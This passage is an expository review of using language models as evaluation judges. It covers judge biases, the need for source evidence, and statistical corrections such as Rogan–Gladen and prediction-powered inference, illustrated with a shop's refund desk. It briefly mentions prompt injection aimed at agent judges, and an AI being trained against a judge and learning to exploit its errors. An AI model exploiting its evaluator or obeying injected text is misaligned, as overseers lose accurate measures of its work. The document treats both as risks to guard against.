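Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' review that explain how they resolve disagreement, 38% use a majority vote, 24% average the ratings and 17% have the raters reach a consensus. One reason to use a single label is that the shop must either send a reply or not. Another is that some minority verdicts are wrong. If one rater in three believes the return window is 30 days when it is 14, the correct answer shouldn't be treated as only two-thirds right.

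But the method of resolving disagreement can change the result. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), people compared 60 pairs of texts to decide which expressed more fear about immigration. Majority voting gave 21 wins for the first text, 21 for the second, 13 ties and 5 pairs without a valid label. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to the reliable ones, produced 29 wins for the first text, 17 for the second and 14 ties from the same ratings. These pairs were unusually difficult, chosen because two scoring methods disagreed about them. Dawid–Skene has no outside source of truth, so it estimates reliability largely from how well raters agree with each other. That works if a rater who disagrees with the others is careless, but it also reduces the influence of someone with an unusual and reasonable view.

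The alternative is to keep the whole distribution of labels, as CH-Wang and colleagues do with their highlighted passages. Their raters agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47) but hardly at all on which words to highlight. They treat this variation as information about the range of people's preferences, and argue that raters would often have endorsed each other's highlights if asked, though they did not ask them. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a way to check by having raters review existing error marks, some their own and some other people's, and comparing how they treat each.

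Keeping the distribution of judgements takes more raters than taking a vote. If 90% of people would accept a reply, three raters will all accept it 73% of the time, but they will also all accept 22% of replies that only 60% of people would accept. Three raters are therefore enough for a rough vote but give little information about how divided people are on a single reply.

The refund desk can use a single label wherever its policy or records determine the answer, with a senior employee deciding disputed cases. Neither determines the right tone, so for tone the desk can have more people rate a smaller sample and report the share who would accept each reply. In both cases it should store every individual rating, because it can't recover them later from a majority label.

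## When can a language model stand in for a human judge?

A language model can grade all 10,000 of the refund desk's monthly replies far faster and more cheaply than people can. But if the model has a systematic bias, it will repeat the same error across all of them, and grading more replies will make the score look more precise without making it more accurate.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

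Setting up an LLM judge involves five choices. The refund desk first decides what the judge will read, such as the draft alone or the draft with the customer's message, order record and refund policy. It then writes a criterion, such as "Does the reply state the policy correctly?", and picks a scale, such as pass or fail. It tells the model how to return its verdict, usually as a short explanation and a label that a program can read. If it runs the judge several times on each draft, it also needs a rule for combining the verdicts.

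The verdict usually takes one of three forms:

| Design | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Score one answer** | Monitoring live replies, checking facts and policy | Misses small differences, and scores can shift when the judge model changes |
| **Compare two answers** | Tone, persuasiveness, choosing between two prompts | The order of the answers can affect the verdict, and seven systems already make 21 pairs |
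| **Score rubric items** | Finding out which requirement fails | Somebody has to write the list, and the judge ignores whatever it omits |

Any of these can include a reference answer, which turns the task into something close to answer matching.

A ten-point scale often provides less information than it seems to. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) uses a scale of 0 to 2 because, in an earlier test, GPT-4's scores out of ten formed only three distinct groups when compared with human scores (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). A rise from 7 to 8 on such a scale means nothing. The coarsest scale isn't always best, though. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the closest agreement between models and people on a scale of 0 to 5. For deciding whether to send a reply, pass/fail verdicts also let the shop calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity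 directly. The practitioner's review *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* recommends yes/no verdicts for this reason.

Repeating the same prompt and taking a majority vote removes random variation but not bias. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), on 21 of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in most of its repeated verdicts. To reduce a bias, the evaluator has to change something between runs. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) does this for rubrics by rotating the list of possible scores so each score appears equally often in each position.

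Another option is to use a panel of different models. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that five model judges agreed with each other more than with people, so five matching verdicts are weaker evidence than five independent verdicts would be.

### How often judges agree with people

LLM judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of people who had voted on pairs of chatbot answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) notes that agreement between people in that study was about 81% without ties and 63% with them.

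In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on three sets of paired answers:

| Test | What the labels record | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which chatbot answer people preferred | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is objectively correct | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer in a prepared pair is the better one | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

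Chance agreement can't fully explain the low kappas on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute them to it. If the three verdicts were equally common, correcting the raw 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure excludes ties and the kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about which answers are tied.

The choice of judge matters most when one answer is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at predicting people's preferences but 20th at identifying correct answers.

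Model judges also agree more with people when the criterion is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge and people decided whether a reply broke one stated rule. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 among people. On each of the three defined scores in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On cultural questions in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, judges reached 88% of the human level of agreement on answer quality, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

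### The order of the answers

Language model judges often favour an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues suspected that this bias came from either the training data or the left-to-right way models process text, but the cause is still not fully understood. A simple test is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count how often it picks the same position both times.

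In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose a winner did this for between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. The direction of the bias also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference. But on Norman and colleagues' chatbot answers, the same Haiku model was only four percentage points from an even split, so evaluators have to measure the bias on their own task.

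A judge's consistency from run to run is not evidence that it is fair. Of the judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable and also the most biased by position, at 19 points from an even split. Averages can hide position bias, because a judge that wrongly picks the first answer in some pairs and the second in others may look balanced. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), most reversals occur when the two texts are close in quality, so the refund desk would have the most trouble choosing between two similar prompts.

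The usual remedy for order effects, from Zheng and colleagues, is to run the judge on both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55% of verdicts from a panel of older open models reversed when the two outputs swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Calling all those pairs ties removes the effect of order, but also any real preference the judges had.

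### Length

A language model judge may prefer longer answers because detail often accompanies quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) isolates this bias by giving judges pairs of answers with the same content, one terse and one elaborated. GPT-4o-mini picked the elaborated version every time but marked down obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance rather than length.

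Cheap judges had a strong bias toward more elaborate answers, while leading judges had almost none. The study's fitted model implies that, given two equally good answers, Llama 3.1 8B would choose the more elaborate one about 86% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 about 51%, though the Opus figure comes from a single set of answers.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. One of them was GPT-4o-mini, which suggests this correlation can miss length bias. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can hide a length preference that is obvious when both answers have the same content.

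### The judge's own family

If a GPT model gives high marks to GPT answers, it may be biased or the answers may be good. A better test has judges from the same model family and from other families score the same answer. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, a simple comparison made Qwen look biased by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. With the answer held fixed, all four families tested favoured their own, by 3 to 8 points.

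*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias appeared with and without a rubric, and revealing the models' names reduced it only slightly.

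Judges probably favor their own family's text partly because it is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' data, each word fragment of that text was about twice as predictable to the judge as other text, and adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%. Shared errors could also contribute. A model that wrongly classes a drug as safe may recommend it, then approve that recommendation as judge. Either way, the refund desk should not use a Claude judge alone to decide whether Claude or GPT writes better replies.

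### Authority, and judges that correct themselves

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested seven biases, including deference to authority. For that test they added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the correct ones plain. They then tried two remedies. One was to warn the judge about the bias in advance, and the other was to have it critique its first verdict and decide again. These are the shares of correct answers each judge chose in the authority test:

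| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning beforehand | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

Across all seven biases, self-critique improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. It generally helped more than a warning, except with authority bias. There, Opus 4.6 started with 106 wrong verdicts, and the warning fixed 62 while self-critique fixed only 28. In its critiques, the model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased.

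These gains may not carry over fully to ordinary use. In the authority test, the wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored 100%. At the refund desk, a reply that cites the right policy clause is better than one that cites nothing. The shop should test any warning on good replies with real citations as well as on bad replies with invented ones.

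### When a bias is a sign of quality

The same problem affects attempts to correct for length. Suppose elaborate replies keep winning the refund desk's comparisons. Customers may be better served by detail, or the judge may simply like it. Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot separate the two. In their model, the appeal of an answer is

appeal = quality + c × elaboration

where elaboration is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, and c is the judge's bias. If we raise the quality of every elaborate answer by 0.5 and lower c by 0.5, every predicted verdict stays the same. More data doesn't help. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about c, even when the researchers collected 26 times as many.

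Correcting for length without other evidence therefore requires assuming that quality is unrelated to length. That assumption was useful on LLMBar, whose hardest pairs include worse answers made to look attractive. A correction for length and format raised one judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on one group of those pairs. On SummEval, where people tended to give longer summaries higher scores, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, another test, the share fell from 58% to 52%, but GPT-4 produced the "true" ranking, so SummEval is better evidence about what people value. The LLMBar result is also not fully comparable with the other two because its correction used human labels.

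Xu and colleagues suggest two solutions. An evaluator can measure c by including terse and elaborate versions of the same content, or can collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in their tests, but even with 40 it applied a helpful one only 59% of the time.

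### What the judge has to see

A better judge can't make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources did not include it. A judge given only this reply found no error in three attempts. It caught the error when it was also given the sources, one of which included a price range.

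On a large test of factual claims, three language-model judges had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source material and 78% to 80% with it. Using a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much did not close that gap. For example, a judge that hasn't been given a store's 14-day return policy can pass a draft reply that promises customers 30 days.

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source. Giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false alarms somewhat.

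A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single correct answer, but for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision gained from the source. This is likely because a judge may treat a good summary as wrong when it differs from the reference.

A judge that lacks evidence does more damage when an AI revises its work in response to the judge's feedback. In one test, the AI's answers met 84% of their requirements at first. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, they met 70%. Telling the AI to revise, with no feedback, raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. If the refund desk's judge can't see the policy, the shop should not let the judge's comments change the drafts.

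### Judges that run their own checks

An agent judge can look for missing evidence before giving its verdict, for example by opening a payment record, running code or searching for a source. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes four additions to an ordinary judge: tools for getting evidence, planning to decide what to check, memory to keep the findings, and several agents that divide the work or challenge each other. Asking several models for the same overall score does not count, because none of them checks anything new.

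So far, agent judges have not reliably outscored ordinary reasoning judges on standard tests. On JudgeBench, the best of five agent judges scored 67% and the others 45% to 52%, while three ordinary reasoning judges scored 65% to 68%. On RM-Bench, the best agent judge led by about ten points. All of these judges were small models, and the tests supply two finished answers, which gives an agent little reason to search for anything. Agents should have a larger advantage when the evidence lies outside the text, for example when a draft says "we have refunded you" and only the payment system shows whether that is true.

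Agent judges also cost more, take longer and can fail in new ways. They may check the wrong claim or misread a result, and text they read may contain instructions meant to manipulate them. The refund desk's judge should be able to read payment records but not change them.

### Judges that go stale

A judge can become less accurate when the system it grades changes. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on mathematics answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on them. The judges were fairly small models, so the figures may not apply to a leading model with no special training as a judge.

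The judge can also change, because companies sometimes update the models they host without telling users, as Norman and colleagues warn. The refund desk should record which version it uses and regularly rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled replies. If its scores on that set move, the judge has changed. When the shop replaces the model that writes the drafts, it also needs to label replies from the new model, because the old set doesn't contain that model's mistakes.

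### When an unchecked judge is good enough

The best recent evidence for LLM judges comes from tasks that are hard even for experts. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which compared pairs of research reports, the LLM judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. That result is based on only 50 human judgements, and the interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%. A judge's bias may also be too small to change a ranking. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, judges were slightly lenient towards models from their own families, but adjusting for this did not substantially change how the models compared.

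The strongest evidence against using a model in place of a human judge comes from *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026). They argue that many comparisons are unfair to people because the model is compared with a group's combined rating, while people are compared with one another. A combined rating contains less noise and is easier to agree with, so they compared each person with the median of the other raters. On how well a message described a change to a program, people then scored 0.65 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and the best of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 0.54. On how well it explained why the change was made, people scored 0.78 and the best model scored 0.64.

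The models departed even from ratings on which all the human raters agreed, so the gap was not limited to ambiguous cases. Choosing items on which the human raters disagree makes those raters look worse, which is why the models sometimes seemed to beat them on disputed items. A person put in the model's place had a similar lead over the other raters. The study reused prompts written for older models, so better instructions might narrow the gap.

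These results suggest that the answer depends on the task. An unchecked judge, one that nobody has compared with human labels on the task, is reasonable when its mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. The refund desk could use one to decide which drafts an employee reads first, or to drop a prompt that does far worse than another. Even then, the criterion should be specific, the judge should see the policy and the order, and it should not be from the same model family as any model it is comparing.

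The shop needs to check the judge against human labels before using it to estimate how many replies are wrong, because a judge can rank systems correctly while being too strict or too lenient with all of them. It also needs this check before using the judge to choose between two nearly equal systems, where the order in which the judge sees the answers may decide the result, or to train an AI, which may learn to exploit the judge's errors. The same is true before the judge approves replies that nobody else will read, since a wrong promise would reach the customer.

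## How many human labels does a model judge still need?

Human labels can correct a judge's score as well as check it. Suppose the shop wants to know what share of its refund desk's replies are good. The judge has scored 5,000 replies and passed 78% of them. An employee has labelled 200 other replies, chosen at random from the same month, and the judge has scored those too.

In this example the true share is 80%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the 200 labelled replies match those rates exactly:

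| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good reply** | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| **Bad reply** | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | 156 | 44 | 200 |

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

The judge passes some good replies and, by mistake, some bad ones. If θ is the true share of good replies and p is the share the judge passes, then

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

p = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

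The judge wrongly fails 8% of all replies and wrongly passes 6%, so its score is two points too low. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 5,000), is only 1.1 points. The shop would therefore report a range of 76.9% to 79.1%, which doesn't include the true figure.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out the direction of the bias for a judge with these error rates. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when 75% of replies are good. The raw score is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are. The judge would pass 60% of replies if half were good, and 87% if 95% were good.

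A judge like this makes systems look more alike than they are. The formula for p can be rewritten as

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ

where J is Youden's J, here 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. Each point of real quality moves the score by only 0.6 points. If one system writes 80% good replies and another writes 70%, the judge passes 78% and 72%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

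Solving the same formula for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J = (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.80

The estimate is right, but its margin of error is large because the shop has to estimate the judge's specificity from 40 bad replies and its sensitivity from 160 good ones. The variance has one term for the 5,000 scored replies, one for the bad labelled replies and one for the good ones:

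variance = [p(1 − p)/5,000 + (1 − θ)² × 0.7 × 0.3/40 + θ² × 0.9 × 0.1/160] / J²

variance = [0.000034 + 0.000210 + 0.000360] / 0.36 = 0.00168

The margin is 1.96 × √0.00168, or 8.0 points. If the shop used only the 200 human labels, the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 5.5 points. With this correction, the judge makes the estimate less precise.

Most of the loss in precision comes from dividing by J². Lee and colleagues give a formula for when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge scores. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when half the outputs are good, and about 0.89 when 80% are. They checked seven judges against votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two chatbot answers. None met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test, even the small GPT-4.1-mini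 met it, so whether a judge qualifies also depends on the task.

Lee and colleagues recommend a confidence interval computed by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind both sensitivity and specificity, which guards against overconfidence when labels are few. In simulations with 1,000 scored outputs and 200 labelled ones, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level of quality. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the quality level where false positives and false negatives cancel out.

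### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for the judge's average error instead of estimating its sensitivity and specificity. On the 200 labelled replies, the judge passed 78% and the employee passed 80%, so the judge's pass rate was two percentage points too low. PPI adds those two points to the judge's 78% pass rate on the other 5,000 replies, giving an estimate of 80%.

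The judge and the employee disagreed on 28 of the 200 replies, or 14%. The variance of their differences is 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.1396, and the variance of the estimate is

0.78 × 0.22/5,000 + 0.1396/200 = 0.000732

This gives a margin of 5.3 points, slightly narrower than with human labels alone. PPI works even if no one knows why the judge errs, whereas the length corrections Xu and colleagues tested address only one suspected cause.

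A refinement called PPI++ also decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the 5,000 − judge's pass rate on the 200)

With λ at 0 the shop uses only the human labels, and with λ at 1 it uses ordinary PPI. The judge's labels can help correct for an unlucky random sample. Suppose only 150 of the 200 sampled replies were good, so the employee passed 75%. The judge would also pass about 75% of them, but 78% of the other 5,000, which suggests that the labelled replies are worse than usual. With λ at 0.54, PPI++ would therefore raise the estimate from 75% to 76.6%.

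Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the value of λ that minimises the variance:

λ = (5,000/5,200) × θ(1 − θ) × J / [p(1 − p)] = 0.96 × 0.096/0.1716 = 0.54

The gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For pass/fail verdicts,

ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)] = 0.36 × 0.16/0.1716 = 0.336

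variance = (0.16/200) × (1 − 0.336 × 5,000/5,200) = 0.000542

The margin is 4.6 points, the smallest of any method that gets the right answer:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 78% | ±1.1 | The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel |
| Rogan–Gladen | 80% | ±8.0 | Sensitivity and specificity are the same on labelled and unlabelled replies |
| Human labels alone | 80% | ±5.5 | The labelled replies are a random sample |
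| PPI | 80% | ±5.3 | The judge's average error is the same on labelled and unlabelled replies |
| PPI++ | 80% | ±4.6 | The labelled replies are a random sample of the same kind of replies |

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as PPI. They also tested the methods on real votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen.

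PPI++ was the best correction in that test, but it may not have been worth using. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added very little information. PPI++ also has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

The method extends beyond pass rates. For judge scores from 1 to 5, Chen and colleagues recommend learning the average human score for each judge score, which gives narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relation between judge and human scores isn't linear. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to search, where people label single documents but measures such as Precision@K, the share of the top K results that are relevant, describe a whole query.

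### Old labels

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which is that it can survive a change in quality. Suppose the shop labels its 200 replies in March, and in April the share of good replies falls from 80% to 60%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it passes 66% of April's replies. With the March labels, the methods then give these estimates:

| Method | Estimate for April (true value 60%) |
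|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% |
| PPI | 68% |
| PPI++ | 74% |
| Human labels from March | 80% |

PPI++ does worse than PPI here because it gives more weight to the March labels. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan–Gladen, since teams often collect labels once and reuse them on new data.

But their argument holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is doubtful when quality falls. If April's replies are worse because the AI has started to misstate a new policy, the judge may miss that mistake more often than it missed the mistakes in March's replies. Its specificity would then fall, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be wrong too. The shop can avoid both problems by labelling a fresh random sample in April and using PPI++.

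### Which replies to label

With Rogan–Gladen, the mix of good and bad labelled replies affects the margin. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best mix:

bad labels / good labels ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For the refund desk this is 0.28 × √3, or 0.49, so about 66 of the 200 labels should be for bad replies and 134 for good ones. That gives a margin of 7.9 points, against 8.6 for an equal split. The random sample, with 40 bad replies and 160 good ones, already gives 8.0, so the rule helps very little here. It matters more when a random sample would contain very few replies of one kind.

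It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows which replies are good until someone has read them. The method starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to estimate the error rates. After that, the shop could take known bad replies from its complaint files, if the judge is as accurate on them as on other bad replies. It should not pick replies that the judge marked as bad, because this distorts the sensitivity and specificity the shop is trying to measure.

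### Comparing two systems with one correction

If the shop is choosing between two AIs, it can save work by labelling replies from only one of them and using the same sensitivity and specificity to correct both scores. The specificity terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. A raw gap of 6 points becomes 6/0.6 = 10 points, which is correct if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both AIs.

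If the judge treats the two AIs' replies differently, a shared correction can make the error larger. Suppose 80% of the current AI's replies are good and 85% of the new one's are. The judge passes 30% of bad replies from either AI, but it passes only 80% of the new AI's good replies, compared with 90% of the current one's, because the new AI writes tersely. It therefore passes 78% of the current AI's replies and 72.5% of the new one's. The new AI appears 5.5 points worse, and the shared correction widens that gap to 9.2 points. With separate labels for the new AI, the shop would find a J of 0.5 and recover the right answer, (0.725 − 0.3)/0.5 = 85%.

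Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and two judges decided whether each model's reasoning led to the correct answer. The judges saw neither the final answer nor an answer key. On the biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These were the results:

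| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| J on Gemma 3's answers | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| J on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.382 | 0.528 |
| Raw difference (true value +4.8) | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already ranked the two models in the wrong order, mainly because both judges marked about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers wrong but almost none of Qwen's. The shared correction made the difference two or three times as large, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. With separate labels, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the gap.

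Fiedler therefore recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, each with a confidence interval. In biology, an evaluator would have seen a warning in these figures, but an interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the true accuracy gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels put it less than one point behind, and its intervals contained the true value.

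Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but only 33% and 31% were correct. Both scores were more than double the true values, yet the raw difference of 2.5 points between them was almost exactly right.

The compared models are small, and the judges had to solve the questions themselves, so a leading model judging with an answer key would probably have a much higher J. But the algebra applies to any judge, and it is safest to label replies from every system in the comparison.

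### Why high agreement does not guarantee a correct ranking

Agreement measures how often a judge is wrong, but not whether it passes bad replies or fails good ones. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of each system's replies. If 80% of System A's replies are good and all the judge's mistakes are false passes, A scores 90%. If 85% of System B's replies are good and all the judge's mistakes are false fails, B scores 75%, which is 15 points below A even though B is the better system.

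Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general bound on a judge's bias. If the judge agrees with human labels at rate r, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only when two systems differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement that is 20 percentage points, far more than the usual gap between leading models.

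In the worst case, a judge ranks models in reverse order, and this is realistic when the models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A gets the same 90 right and 2 more, and model B gets the same 90 right and 8 more. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong and the models' wrong answers right, so A scores 98 and B scores 92. If all the models are right wherever the judge is, the ranking is exactly reversed.

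High agreement can also give false confidence in a statistical test. In simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* used a biased judge to compare two groups of outputs with no real difference. A sound test would report a difference 5% of the time. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect", probably because a judge with little random error makes even a small bias look statistically significant. Pass/fail verdicts were safer, but a kappa of 0.81 could still have a false-finding rate of about 37%.

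Bias can also hide a real improvement. In an invented example from the same paper, a new prompt made an AI's feedback plainer and shorter and raised its quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favored long texts, so its scores showed no difference between the versions, even though its agreement with human scores was 0.83. With 15 human labels for each version, PPI estimated the improvement at 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

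### The factor-of-two limit

Scoring more replies with the judge soon adds little. PPI++ can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, however many replies the judge scores. For the refund desk, that limit is 1/(1 − 0.336), or about 1.5, so the 200 human labels can be worth at most about 300. With 5,000 judge scores, they are already worth 295.

Dorner and colleagues show that for pass/fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ with the best λ. They also prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so an unbiased correction can save at most half the labels.

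Suppose a model gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and the judge is right about 90% of them. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge fails all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones. Half its fails are then mistakes, and each human label used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 labels used alone. A judge that passed 90% of answers at random would have no bias on average and would agree with people 82% of the time, but it would save no labels.

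In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts helped somewhat, but the saving still stayed below two for the strongest models. All these models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

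The limit rises if the judge is more accurate than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to three quarters of the labels. A judge can be more accurate when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as may be the case if the judge can see the refund policy and the order record. But a more accurate judge does not guarantee a large saving. The refund desk's judge is right on 86% of replies, while 80% of the AI's replies are good, yet each human label used with this judge is worth only 1.5 labels used without it.

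The judge also becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the share of good replies rises to 95% and the judge's error rates stay the same, each label is worth at most 1.18, because the judge's false fails then far outnumber the bad replies it catches.

### Accepting a small bias

The factor-of-two limit applies only to unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accept a small bias to reduce random error. Their method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. These intervals narrow as labels accumulate.

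On tests of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

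The method can be less accurate than unbiased ones when there are many labels, because random error shrinks as labels accumulate but a bias from wrong limits may not. Shen and colleagues prove this for limits fixed at single values. Their theory doesn't cover the version they tested, which uses the same labels to set the limits and to make the estimate. When failures are rare, as at a refund desk with mostly good replies, the most damaging mistake is a wrong limit on how often the judge marks good outputs as failures.

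### How many labels to collect

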